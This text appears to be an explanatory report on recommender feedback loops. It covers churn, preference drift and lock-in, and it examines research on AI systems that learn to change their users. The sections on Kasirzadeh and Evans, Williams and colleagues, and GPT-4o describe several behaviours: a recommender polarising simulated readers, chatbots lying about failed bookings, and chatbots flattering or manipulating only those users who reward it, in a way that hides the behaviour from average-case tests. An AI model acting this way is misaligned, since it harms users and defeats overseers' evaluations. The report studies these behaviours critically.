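A session-level algorithm treats the starting state of the next session as a draw from a fixed distribution, regardless of what the recommender has just done. This is a mistake, because the starting state depends on the state at the end of the last session and on the last recommendation. In the two-state example, a learner built on this assumption treats the narrow share as fixed and arrives at the myopic policy.

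Mazoure and colleagues correct for this with a termination bonus. At the end of each session, the learner receives an extra reward equal to the estimated long-run value of the user's state, assuming the existing policy makes all later recommendations. The algorithm can then keep using short episodes, which need far less data than month-long ones.

In the two-state example, the bonus under the myopic policy is 15 clicks higher for a user who ends up narrow. For a broad user, the focused feed scores 3 + 0.3 · 15 = 7.5 and the varied feed scores 5 + 0.1 · 15 = 6.5, so the learner picks the focused feed. The bonus that makes the learner account for return visits also makes it favor narrowing users. Mazoure and colleagues assume that users' preferences don't change, so this narrowing can't happen in their model.

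Their evidence comes from simulations. They built one by fitting a model to 120,000 interactions by 10,000 users of an unnamed live service, with renewed subscriptions as the long-term goal. The method averaged −0.29 on their scale, compared with −0.69 for the policy that had generated the data and −1.02 for a standard offline reinforcement-learning method. In a public simulator of online shopping, it scored 0.33 when trained on the long-term reward and 0.02 when trained on clicks. A simpler method that ignored later steps scored 0.25 on the long-term reward, but the two methods' error ranges overlap, so this result is only weak evidence that the bonus itself helps.

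The standard correction for training on an old policy's logs weights each recorded step by the new policy's probability of making that recommendation divided by the old policy's. If the new policy is twice as likely to make each of ten successive recommendations, the ratios multiply to a weight of 1,024, and a few records can dominate the estimate. Mazoure and colleagues therefore keep their weights between 0.5 and 2, which introduces some bias.

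*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) criticises earlier recommenders for ignoring the difference in how often the old and new policies visit each state, which nobody can compute in practice. Its system avoids adding the bias this causes by processing each recorded trajectory as a whole. However, reweighting recorded trajectories cannot recover visits that customers never made.

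### When users leave

So far we have assumed that users never leave the platform. Suppose instead that after each session a narrow user leaves for good with probability 5%, perhaps because she is tired of the topic. If she stays, she changes state with the same probabilities as before. Leaving is then an absorbing state. If nobody replaces the users who leave, the only stationary outcome is an empty platform, so all four policies have a long-run average of zero clicks.

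Clicks per active user would give little warning that users are leaving. Under the always-focused policy, the remaining group eventually shrinks by 3.7% per session, but its members still click about 6.7 times each.

If a new broad user replaces each person who leaves, the population under the always-focused policy settles at 67% narrow instead of 75%. On a platform of 1,000 users, about 98 broad users then turn narrow after each session, 64 narrow users turn broad, and 34 narrow users leave and are replaced by broad newcomers. The people who stay are exactly as likely to change as before. Among long-time users, 73% are narrow, so most of the apparent improvement comes from the newcomers. This is a form of survivorship bias, because a snapshot of current users leaves out the people who became narrow under the policy and then left.

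Departures also change which policy gets the most clicks from a full platform:

| Chance that a narrow user leaves after a session | Always focused: narrow share | Always focused: clicks per session | Myopic: narrow share | Myopic: clicks per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 6.75 | 50% | 6.50 |
| 5% | 67% | 6.37 | 41% | 6.22 |
| 11.1% (1/9) | 60% | 6.00 | 33% | 6.00 |
| 20% | 52% | 5.59 | 26% | 5.79 |

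When the departure rate is above 1/9, the myopic policy gets more clicks overall than the always-focused policy. The always-focused policy gives up some clicks to make users narrow, and at these rates narrow users leave too soon to make up for the lost clicks.

These figures assume that replacements are immediate and free. If recruiting users is difficult, the platform may care more about how much each person clicks before she leaves. With a departure rate of 5%, the totals for a user who starts broad are:

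| Policy | Average sessions before leaving | Average clicks before leaving | Clicks per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always varied | 87 | 395 | 4.54 |
| Myopic | 49 | 305 | 6.22 |
| Always focused | 30 | 189 | 6.37 |
| Reverse of myopic | 42 | 127 | 3.00 |

The always-focused policy gets the most clicks per session on a full platform, but the always-varied policy gets more than twice as many in total from each person, because people whose interests stay broad don't leave. Which measure is right can't be determined from the stationary distribution alone, because it depends on how easily the platform finds new users. Most platforms fall somewhere between always replacing users who leave and never replacing them.

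This conflict can't arise in Spotify's theoretical model, because it assumes that users' departures don't depend on recommendations. Maystre and colleagues made this assumption mainly to keep user histories finite. It is reasonable for choosing one podcast on one banner, but it would be a poor assumption for a policy that governs the whole feed.

### Who stays and who arrives

A policy can change the make-up of an audience without changing any user's preferences. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) studies a recommender that is given the preferences of different user types but not the current user's type. The session continues after a like and ends after a dislike. Users' types never change, so the recommender affects only which users stay.

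In one example, half of the users are enthusiasts, who like items from a niche category 95% of the time, and half are casual users, who like them only 10% of the time. Enthusiasts like items from a mainstream category 79% of the time and casual users 81%. A myopic recommender chooses mainstream items, which users like 80% of the time on average, and gets an average of 4.01 likes per user. The best policy always recommends niche items and gets an average of 9.55.

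It does so at the expense of casual users, who make up half of the total. They give 0.1 likes on average instead of 4.3, while enthusiasts give 19 instead of 3.8. Keinan and Ben-Porat define social welfare as the average number of likes per user, so the policy is optimal by that standard. They also prove that, given suitable probabilities, the best policy can outperform the myopic one by any factor.

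Judged by the like rate among users who remain, the niche policy would seem to improve with each item. Of 1,000 users, 525 like the first item and stay, and 475 of these are enthusiasts. The like rate is 52.5% for the first item, 87% for the second and 94% for the third. It rises because people who dislike the category leave. Nobody's taste has changed, and the recommender still recommends the same category every time.

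That model draws the user for each new session from the same fixed population, whereas De Pasquale and colleagues describe a model in which newcomers resemble the people already on the platform. It starts with 1,000 users, 495 in Group 1 and 505 in Group 2. In each round, a Group 1 user has a 40% chance of getting a recommendation, and a Group 2 user, who is slightly more interested in the content, has a 50% chance. Users who get no recommendation leave, and a newcomer immediately replaces each one. The chance that a newcomer belongs to a given group equals that group's current share of users.

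If Group 1's share is p, its expected share one round later is approximately p · (0.9 + 0.1p). The share falls from 49.5% to about 26% after ten rounds and 11% after twenty, and continues towards zero. De Pasquale and colleagues call the result a biased equilibrium and stress that it can develop from a population that was almost perfectly balanced at the start. Meanwhile, the proportion of all users who get a recommendation rises from 45% towards 50%, although neither group's chance of getting one has improved.

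Most of this decline comes from how newcomers arrive. If 49.5% of newcomers in every round came from Group 1, as in the original population, the group's share would settle at 45%.

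## Do reinforcement learners learn to change their users?

In the two-state example, a recommender with a discount factor above 10/11 gets the most clicks by turning broad users narrow. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that social media algorithms already do something similar. He wrote that an algorithm that maximises clicks will "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". In his account, people with extreme political views click more predictably, so the algorithm learns to make people more extreme. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

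His argument combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the algorithm has an incentive to change users, meaning that doing so would raise its reward. The second is that a learning algorithm will learn to change them. The third, and strongest, is that the systems on real platforms are doing so now.

Whether a recommender has an incentive to make its users more predictable depends on the users. Someone who ignores every item is perfectly predictable but never clicks. Making users more predictable increases total clicks only if it raises the chance that they click on the best item available, and by enough to make up for the clicks lost while changing them, as it can in the two-state example.

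### How a myopic learner can end up shifting its users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. A recommender can cause one by changing what its users want or by changing who uses the platform. Such shifts can be harmless or even welcome, as when a collision-warning system works well and its later data contain fewer crashes. They are a problem when a designer wants an algorithm to get better at predicting users and it makes users easier to predict instead.

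An incentive can exist without affecting what an algorithm learns. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden from a learner if the learner would not pick up the rewarded behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited training. Their experiments show that setting the discount factor to zero can fail to hide the incentive to change users, even though the benefit of changing them comes only later.

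In one test, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. A program that always cooperates scores 0 per round and one that always defects scores −0.5, but a myopic program should still defect. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour in this test because it gives up reward now to create better conditions later, as a recommender does when it shows a broad user a focused feed.

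When trained with REINFORCE and a discount factor of zero, the program almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Large populations with short intervals often learned to cooperate, even though the rewards and discount factor hadn't changed.

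The two-state example shows how this can happen. Suppose a platform runs several versions of its recommender, all with a discount factor of zero and each with its own group of users, half of whom start out narrow. Random variation in training produces one version that shows everyone the focused feed. It gets fewer clicks at first than the versions that follow the myopic policy, but overtakes them in the fifth session. If the platform waits at least that long, then compares the latest session's clicks and copies the version with the most, the always-focused version spreads. Selection can therefore spread a version that gets more clicks by changing its users, even when every version is trained only on immediate clicks.

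Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation when selection took place after every round, which leaves no time for a delayed benefit to appear before selection. Their explanation is that a program that cooperates now has probably been cooperating for a while, so its previous move has already put it in a good position. A habitual cooperator earns 0 in the current round and a habitual defector earns −0.5, so even a one-round comparison favours the cooperator. Likewise, an always-focused recommender that has run for months gets more clicks today than a myopic one, because most of its users are already narrow. A one-day comparison would mix the quality of today's recommendations with the effects of earlier ones.

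To isolate this second mechanism, they dropped the population and used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. With a discount factor of zero, 10 of 30 runs still ended with the program mostly cooperating. But this result required a particular starting state and one artificial memory of a past round, and without them the program always learned to defect.

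A second test used ordinary prediction. The program had to guess two random numbers that each averaged zero, so zero was the best guess for both. But guessing above 0.5 for one number removed the random variation from the other in the next round. This added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but reduced the error later. The program kept guessing zero under standard training, but often learned to guess above 0.5 under population-based training.

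Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. In the two-state example, the always-focused version would hand its newly narrowed users to a competitor, which would collect the extra clicks. Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its original level in both tests but did not work in the group's simulated news service.

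That simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article always increases her interest in its topic, and users who are more interested in the top article become more likely to return, so users change no matter which algorithm makes the recommendations. The recommender only learns to predict clicks and does no planning. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training and selected for accuracy, predictions improved faster, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests moved further overall. At equal accuracy, population-based training produced more change above 60% accuracy and less below it. The experiment shows that selection can speed up a drift that is already under way, which is a weaker result than showing that selection can create one.

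Platforms also select among recommenders, even without population-based training. A company that runs an A/B test for several weeks and launches the winner chooses partly by how each version has affected its own group of users. It compares far fewer versions than Krueger and colleagues did, so there is less chance that one happens to benefit from shifting its users.

### From recommendation to reward through the user's opinions

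Kasirzadeh and Evans studied recommenders that plan ahead by design. They analysed their incentive to change users with a causal influence diagram, which uses squares for decisions, circles for uncertain facts about the world and diamonds for rewards. An arrow into a circle or diamond means that one thing affects another, and an arrow into a square shows what the decision-maker knows.

One path through their diagram is the intended one. The recommender shows an article, the user's click enters the recorded state, and the click produces a reward. Another path runs through interests that the recommender cannot observe:

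recommendation now → user's hidden interests → response to the next recommendation → later reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans use definitions from Tom Everitt and colleagues. They say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on anything that lies on a path from its decision to its reward, and an instrumental goal if it can also influence that thing to raise its expected reward. The diagram can show that the path exists, but whether a change in users' interests would increase clicks depends on how people respond.

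"User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems" calls user tampering learnable when the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden interests. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one state, its learned policy makes a different recommendation from the one it would have made had it been trained the same way in a world where recommendations did not affect interests.

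In the two-state example, the chances of changing state in that imaginary world would be the same whichever feed the user saw, so the myopic policy would be best at any discount factor. A patient recommender that shows broad users the focused feed is therefore exploiting user tampering. The myopic recommender raises the narrow share from 25% to 50%, but it is not exploiting user tampering, because the definition covers learned strategies and excludes side effects, however large.

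Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish user tampering from reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the function that scores its results. Changing a reader's politics changes how likely she is to click, which is part of the environment, but not the rule that each click earns one point. Several proposed solutions to reward tampering assume that the hidden quantity has no effect on what the system observes next. A recommender can't meet this condition, because it learns about people's interests from their clicks.

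### A recommender that polarises simulated readers

To find out whether a learner would use this path, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a service that makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. They gave each of five user types an initial probability of clicking on an article from each source:

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
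|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The recommender's state doesn't include these numbers, only how many articles it has recommended from each source and how many of them the user has clicked on. The recommender earns one point per click, with a discount factor of 0.999, so a click on the last recommendation is worth 97% of a click on the first.

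When a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, the polarisation rule in the appendix multiplies her probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users. The main text caps the probabilities at 0.75 because the researchers considered users who click on everything unrealistic, but the formula in the appendix caps them at 1. The researchers describe their rule as greatly simplified. They based it on the finding by Christopher Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

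The researchers trained the recommender with a simple form of Q-learning that doesn't use a neural network. Large platforms would need one, but the simple form is mathematically guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy, so the researchers could expect it to find the polarising policy if that policy was optimal. They then ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each user.

With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the episode showing centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. For the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which the users were now more likely to click on. It did the same with right-wing users, with left and right swapped. The pattern also appeared with users it had not encountered in training, including some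 with more extreme views.

The centrist was the exception and mostly got articles that suited her initial preferences. The polarisation rule doesn't apply to centrists, so the recommender had nothing to gain by showing her articles she disliked. She is a useful control because her case suggests that the recommender showed the other users opposing articles for the later effect.

How much the recommender gains from polarising users depends on the polarisation factor. Suppose it already knows the strong-left user's type, and each right-wing article raises her chance of clicking on left-wing ones by exactly 10%. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18, because the first seven raise her chance of clicking on a left-wing article from 0.4 to the cap of 0.75. But if each right-wing article raised that chance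 by only 2%, showing even one would slightly reduce the total. The break-even point is about 2.6%, so a modest change in the assumed factor can determine whether polarising her increases total clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans plot the rewards without stating the size of the gain. They report "similar cumulative rewards" for a crude baseline policy that picked sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stayed with whichever had the highest click rate. They find this worrying, because training repeatedly converged on the polarising policy even though a less manipulative one would have done about as well. However, a third of the baseline's random recommendations come from the opposing side, so it also polarises left-wing and right-wing users. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a recommender would lose in reward by avoiding polarisation altogether.

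The more basic limitation is that the researchers wrote the polarisation effect into the simulation. Their result is good evidence that a capable learner will exploit such an effect if it exists and is large enough, but it can't show that real readers respond this way. The same limitation applies to Krueger and colleagues' news service and to *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, in which Carroll, Dragan and colleagues compared the shifts caused by reinforcement-learning, myopic and fixed policies. The effect would also be harder to find on a real platform, where there are far more than three sources and many other things influence users between visits.

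### The simpler explanation

In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, zdgroff (2021) was sceptical of Russell's third claim. zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would learn to change its users but doubted that existing ones did. zdgroff argued that making people more predictable is hard, and that any benefit would probably be tiny compared with random noise and with the benefit of showing people what they already want to click on. zdgroff also distinguished changes in preferences from changes in information, since someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may watch many more of its videos without wanting anything different from before.

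The commenter reallyeli offered a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows it to them, and they become more extreme as a result. The algorithm doesn't need to learn a strategy for changing anyone. Its behaviour corresponds to the myopic policy in the two-state example.

The two explanations could produce similar harm but call for different remedies. If a recommender polarises people because it has learned that this increases later rewards, a shorter horizon removes that incentive, but it changes nothing if the recommender does so because extreme content gets immediate clicks. In the two-state example, lowering the discount factor below 10/11 reduces the narrow share from 75% to 50%, but lowering it further never returns the share to 25%.

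Other replies defended Russell. According to nora, his conclusion follows if people's preferences are malleable and the algorithms are powerful enough to detect this, and nora thought both conditions were probably true. Flodorner pointed out that Facebook had experimented with deep reinforcement learning for its notifications, which suggests at least some planning, although the published paper didn't show whether a myopic method would have done as well. Ozzie Gooen argued that news organisations already change what people want, so an algorithm that steers people towards them must have some influence too.

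In reply to Gooen, zdgroff argued that prolonged exposure takes many recommendations, and that the clicks on those recommendations should influence the algorithm far more than any later change in behaviour. Nobody in the discussion had the figures to compare these effects for a real platform.

When SamClarke questioned whether it made sense to ask about an algorithm's intentions, reallyeli asked instead whether training would still produce a recommender that showed so much extreme content if that content did not make people's views more predictable. reallyeli guessed that it would, since extreme content also gets clicks in the short term. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation relies on the same comparison. Researchers can make this comparison in a simulation by turning off the polarisation rule and retraining the recommender, but they cannot remove real users' capacity to change.

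reallyeli proposed a more practical test, in which an algorithm chooses between an item that people are likely to click on and one that fewer people click on but that polarises those who do. A myopic learner would pick the first, so if the algorithm consistently picked the second, that would be evidence of a longer-term strategy. zdgroff suggested exposing one randomly chosen group to a recommender, then putting everyone in the same environment and checking whether the exposed group had become more predictable. That experiment could show that a recommender changes people, but not that it learned to do so because of the later reward.

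### Chatbots trained on user approval

The closest later evidence comes from language models. A chatbot trained on its users' ratings is in a feedback loop like a recommender's, but it can write a new response for each person instead of choosing from a catalogue. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated users. Most of the experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model that had already received safety training. In each round, other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's answers, and training made highly rated answers more likely.

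Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In simulated therapy conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted approval for it. When it acted as a booking assistant and its booking tool failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. When asked political questions, it came to agree with even the most extreme views.

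Most of this behaviour is telling people what they already want to hear rather than changing them, because the therapy and political conversations consist of a single reply followed by a rating. The closest match to Kasirzadeh and Evans's path is an experiment in which users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot's advice affected what they did, and those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to encourage users and leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic, and here too the researchers supplied the effect that rewarded the chatbot for influencing users.

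Their most important finding for recommender systems is that a chatbot can learn to give harmful encouragement only to the users who reward it. In one version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of users did. The chatbot learned to recognise them from clues in their background, and it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender also profiled its users before deciding how to treat them. A check on the average user would miss this behaviour, and the 2% version of the chatbot scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

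Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but started talking users out of making them. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations but improved the chatbot's test scores.

Williams and colleagues' main results come from conversations of one or two steps. They tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. They suspect their training method was too weak for longer horizons. Their results are therefore strong evidence that models learn to exploit weaknesses in feedback, but provide little evidence about whether models learn to change people over weeks or months.

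An incident involving real users followed a few months later, in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. According to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the model more agreeable. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company launched the update because users in a small A/B test seemed to like it, which is a poor way to detect excessive agreeableness.

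The incident shows that something like the simulated behaviour can occur in a product with real users. Its cause is uncertain, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The incident also doesn't show that the model planned to change anyone. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. If that is right, reallyeli's simpler explanation fits the failure better than Russell's.

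Researchers disagree about how far feedback is responsible for sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users and agree with them. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that promote users' well-being, argues that sycophancy is a predictable result of rewarding short-term approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this by measuring sycophancy in three families of open models after each stage of training. Developers train a model first on large amounts of text, then on examples of good answers, and then on data about which of two answers people prefer.

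Most of the sycophancy was already present before the preference stage. Across nine comparisons, covering three models and three benchmarks, preference training raised the sycophancy score in four cases, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. The four increases averaged 4.2 percentage points. On this evidence, a finished chatbot that flatters its users may not have learned to do so from their approval.

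Yang and colleagues studied preference data that developers had assembled in advance, whereas Williams and colleagues collected new ratings after every round, so the chatbot's latest behaviour affected what it learned next. GPT-4o's update also drew on ratings from ChatGPT's own users. Preference training on a fixed set of comparisons can teach a model to flatter, but it cannot reward the model for changing the people who made the comparisons.

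## When do users settle into one long-run pattern, and when do they get locked in?

In the two-state example, a narrow user always has some chance of becoming broad again, whichever feed she sees. The chain is therefore ergodic under every policy, and her starting state has no lasting effect. But if some interests are permanent, a single chance event can determine what she sees from then on.

### Two topics that nobody leaves

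Split the narrow state into two topics, L and R, and suppose that a user who enters either one never leaves. After each session, a broad user enters L with probability 0.2 and R with probability 0.1. Otherwise she stays broad and faces the same odds next time. Her chance h of ending up in L therefore satisfies

h = 0.2 + 0.7 · h

which gives h = 2/3. The remaining third of users end up in R. Users stay broad for 3.3 sessions on average, and fewer than 3% are still broad after ten.

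Ergodicity requires every user to end up in the same group of states. Here there are two such groups, each consisting of one absorbing state, so the equation for stationary shares, d = dP, has infinitely many solutions. A population that is 90% L and 10% R stays that way forever, and so does one that is 10% L and 90% R. Predicting where users end up also requires knowing where they started. If 40% of users started in R and the rest started broad, 60% would end up in R.

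Averages also become misleading. Suppose users in L click 9 times per session and users in R click 6 times. A population that started broad eventually averages 8 clicks per session, but each user's long-run average is either 9 or 6. In an ergodic chain, the overall average would also predict each user's long-run average.

Two people with identical interests and the same policy can end up in different topics because of what happened after one early session, and using the feed for longer won't remove the difference. The recommender also has most of its influence in those first few sessions. A platform that later improves the feed for broad users will help newcomers, but not people already in L or R.

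### When leaving is possible but rare

Few interests are permanent. Suppose that after each session a user switches from L to R, or from R to L, with probability 0.001. The chain is now ergodic, and in the long run every user spends half their time in each topic.

The difference between the two groups' chances of being in L shrinks by a factor of 0.998 per session, so half of it remains after about 346 sessions, or almost a year for someone who opens the app daily. At that point, 75% of the users who started in L are in L, compared with 25% of those who started in R, and 71% of all users have never changed topic. It takes more than five years for both groups to come within one percentage point of an even split. The one-in-a-thousand chance of changing topic in each session makes the chain ergodic, but it has little effect on most users in their first year.

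The long-run shares of users in each topic can even reverse the early ones. Suppose users in L move to R with probability 0.002 per session and users in R move to L with probability 0.001. In the long run, only a third of users are in L. But if users who start broad enter L twice as often as R, about 64% are in L after a month of daily use, and R doesn't overtake L until about 230 sessions. This happens because the early shares are determined by the chances of entering each topic, but the long-run shares by the chances of leaving. If most users quit within six months, the early shares describe their experience better.

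### Interests that drift without limit

Researchers usually model tastes as numbers rather than as two or three states, and in such models a user's interests may never settle. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) represent a user's interest in an item as a number that can rise or fall without limit. Each time the recommender shows the item, the number changes by a random amount that may depend on its current value. They prove two theorems about an item that the recommender never stops showing.

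The first theorem requires little more than some chance of a further rise when interest is above a certain threshold, and some chance of a further fall when it is below. Interest then eventually moves further from its starting value than any chosen limit. Jiang and colleagues call this weak degeneracy, which is milder than it sounds. For example, an interest might move one step at a time, away from its starting value with probability 0.4 and back towards it with probability 0.6. It is less than ten steps away 98% of the time, and the long-run share of time it spends at each level is unique. Most people would call this interest stable, but it is weakly degenerate because it will pass any level given unlimited time.

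Under strong degeneracy, interest goes to plus or minus infinity and doesn't come back. To establish this, the second theorem further assumes that the size of each change is limited and that the average change is outwards at both extremes. Each time she sees the item, a very interested user must become more interested by at least a fixed amount on average, and a very uninterested user must become less interested.

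In the simulation, the recommender picked five of 100 items at each step. With two standard learning algorithms, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the same five. Interests drifted much more slowly, but still drifted, when the recommender chose items at random.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that a platform can rule out this drift only by limiting how often it shows each item. The catalogue must then grow at least in proportion to time, or the platform will have to keep repeating at least one item. But their "items" can also be categories, so adding a thousand new videos about the same topic does not add a new item if the user's interest is in the topic.

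Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, found that random fluctuations in interest that average zero slowed the drift but did not stop it. A user who likes an item is still more likely than not to click on it, so her interest rises on average.

Occasional resets do stop it. In this version, a user sometimes loses interest because she has had enough or because something else has come up. If q is the chance of a reset at each step and s is the proportion of built-up interest that survives one, her expected interest stays below

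average change per step × (1/((1 − s) · q) − 1)

In the simulations, the change per step averages 0.005. If a user loses all her built-up interest once every 100 steps on average, the bound is about 0.5. The proof assumes that the recommender has settled on a fixed set of items, but the bound also held in simulations where the set kept changing.

Resets succeed where noise fails because they undo more of the movement in a user's interest the further it has moved. They can also restore ergodicity. If users in L and R each have a 1% chance per session of becoming broad again, then over the long run every user spends about 65% of sessions in L, 32% in R and 3% broad. A spell in either topic still lasts 100 sessions on average, but it is no longer permanent.

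### When estimates and tastes chase each other

Jiang and colleagues treat items as independent, so a click on one provides no information about another. Most recommenders, however, use clicks on some items to predict interest in others. Matrix factorisation, a standard method, describes each user and each item by a short list of features and predicts a like from how well the two lists match. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) analyses such a recommender together with a user whose tastes respond to it.

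The central assumption is that the user's preferences are always slightly stronger than the recommender predicts. She is more likely than predicted to like an item with a positive score, and less likely than predicted to like one with a negative score. For a moderately sensitive user, for example, a predicted 73% chance of liking an item corresponds to a true chance of 85%. When the recommender raises its estimate, her true chance rises above the new estimate, and the process repeats.

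Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items cover every feature dimension, the estimates can stop changing only when they are all zero, which means the recommender predicts a 50% chance of a like for every item. From any other starting point, the user's feature vector gets longer with every expected update. If the features are also uncorrelated, every item's score moves further from zero, so the user comes to like or dislike each item more strongly.

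The paper leaves open how fast this happens. The extra liking fades quickly at high scores. At a score of 3, where the predicted chance of a like is already 95%, the function that drives the drift is about a thousandth as large as it is at a score of 1. So a user's tastes could look settled for years while the vector was still growing. The result also depends on defining her tastes relative to the recommender's estimate. If her tastes stayed fixed, the estimate could catch up with them and the growth would stop.

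The paper also reports a three-week experiment at Facebook, with 37,000 users in each group. Facebook cut the ranking scores of videos with borderline nudity to a tenth for people who had been seeing many of them. These users' interactions with content rose by up to 2% compared with the control group. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that repeated exposure had simply made them want more of the same, although the experiment measured engagement rather than tastes.

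### Preferences that turn towards the feed

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's preferences and each item as arrows of length one. She likes an item if the angle between the two arrows is less than 90 degrees. Seeing an item she likes turns her preferences towards it, and seeing one she dislikes turns them away. If the recommender always shows the same item, their result amounts to

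tan(angle after t recommendations) = tan(starting angle) / (1 + η)ᵗ

where η is the user's sensitivity. With η = 0.1, a user who starts 60 degrees from the item is 34 degrees away after ten recommendations and 6 degrees away after thirty. A user who starts at 120 degrees turns the other way and ends up disliking the item completely. As in the L and R example, there are two permanent outcomes, but here the user's starting side decides between them rather than chance.

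A recommender can very easily get high ratings from such a user, because she will come to love any item she mildly likes at first. If the recommender shows each person the closest available item, everyone near that item converges on it and the differences between them disappear. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. It happens even if users' sensitivity falls over time in proportion to 1/t.

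They therefore consider trying to keep a user's preferences at their starting point instead. Always showing her the closest item fails unless it matches her preferences exactly, but a random mixture can work. If two items lie 30 degrees to either side of her preferences and the recommender picks between them with equal probability, their pulls cancel on average and her preferences stay roughly in place. If the items lie 60 degrees to either side, the balance is unstable. Once her preferences shift slightly towards one item, she likes it more and the other less, and her preferences keep shifting until she dislikes the other. For the mixture to work in this symmetrical case, the items have to be within 45 degrees of her preferences.

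The guarantee requires a catalogue with suitable items on all sides, knowledge of the user's initial preferences, and a user whose sensitivity to recommendations falls over time. If her sensitivity stays constant, every recommendation keeps moving her preferences noticeably, so they never converge. The guarantee also applies only in the long run. Dean and Morgenstern set sensitivity after t recommendations to η/(t + s), and their bound on how far preferences stray is uninformative until t is roughly 29 times s.

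### Attachment to an initial opinion

*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) uses almost the same opinion equation as Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, with weights α for the reader's initial opinion, β for her current opinion and γ for the latest article. Every article is either for a proposal (+1) or against it (−1), and its headline affects her whether or not she clicks. She is more likely to click on articles that match her opinion. The recommender usually shows the position with the higher click rate so far, but with probability ε it shows the other one.

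In their simulations, nearly every reader ended up with a clear majority of articles from one side. Her opinion then averages

(α · initial opinion ± γ · (1 − 2ε)) / (α + γ)

with a plus sign if most articles are in favour. For a reader who starts slightly in favour, at 0.3, and has weights of 0.15, 0.7 and 0.15, their formulas give:

| Chance of showing the less-clicked position | Long-run opinion and click rate, mostly articles in favour | Long-run opinion and click rate, mostly articles against |
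|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60, 77% | −0.30, 63.5% |
| 25% | 0.40, 60% | −0.10, 52.5% |
| 50% (random) | 0.15, 50% | 0.15, 50% |

With little randomness, the same reader can end up either twice as strongly in favour as she was at the start or moderately against, depending on her first few clicks. An average over both outcomes wouldn't describe either one, so Rossi and colleagues analyse them separately. They don't prove that a reader can never switch, and in one of their simulations the early majority later reversed.

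A reader's initial opinion keeps both outcomes away from the extremes, and a strong initial opinion can rule out one outcome. With weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and ε at 5%, a reader whose initial opinion is above 0.45 or below −0.45 should get most of her articles from her own side.

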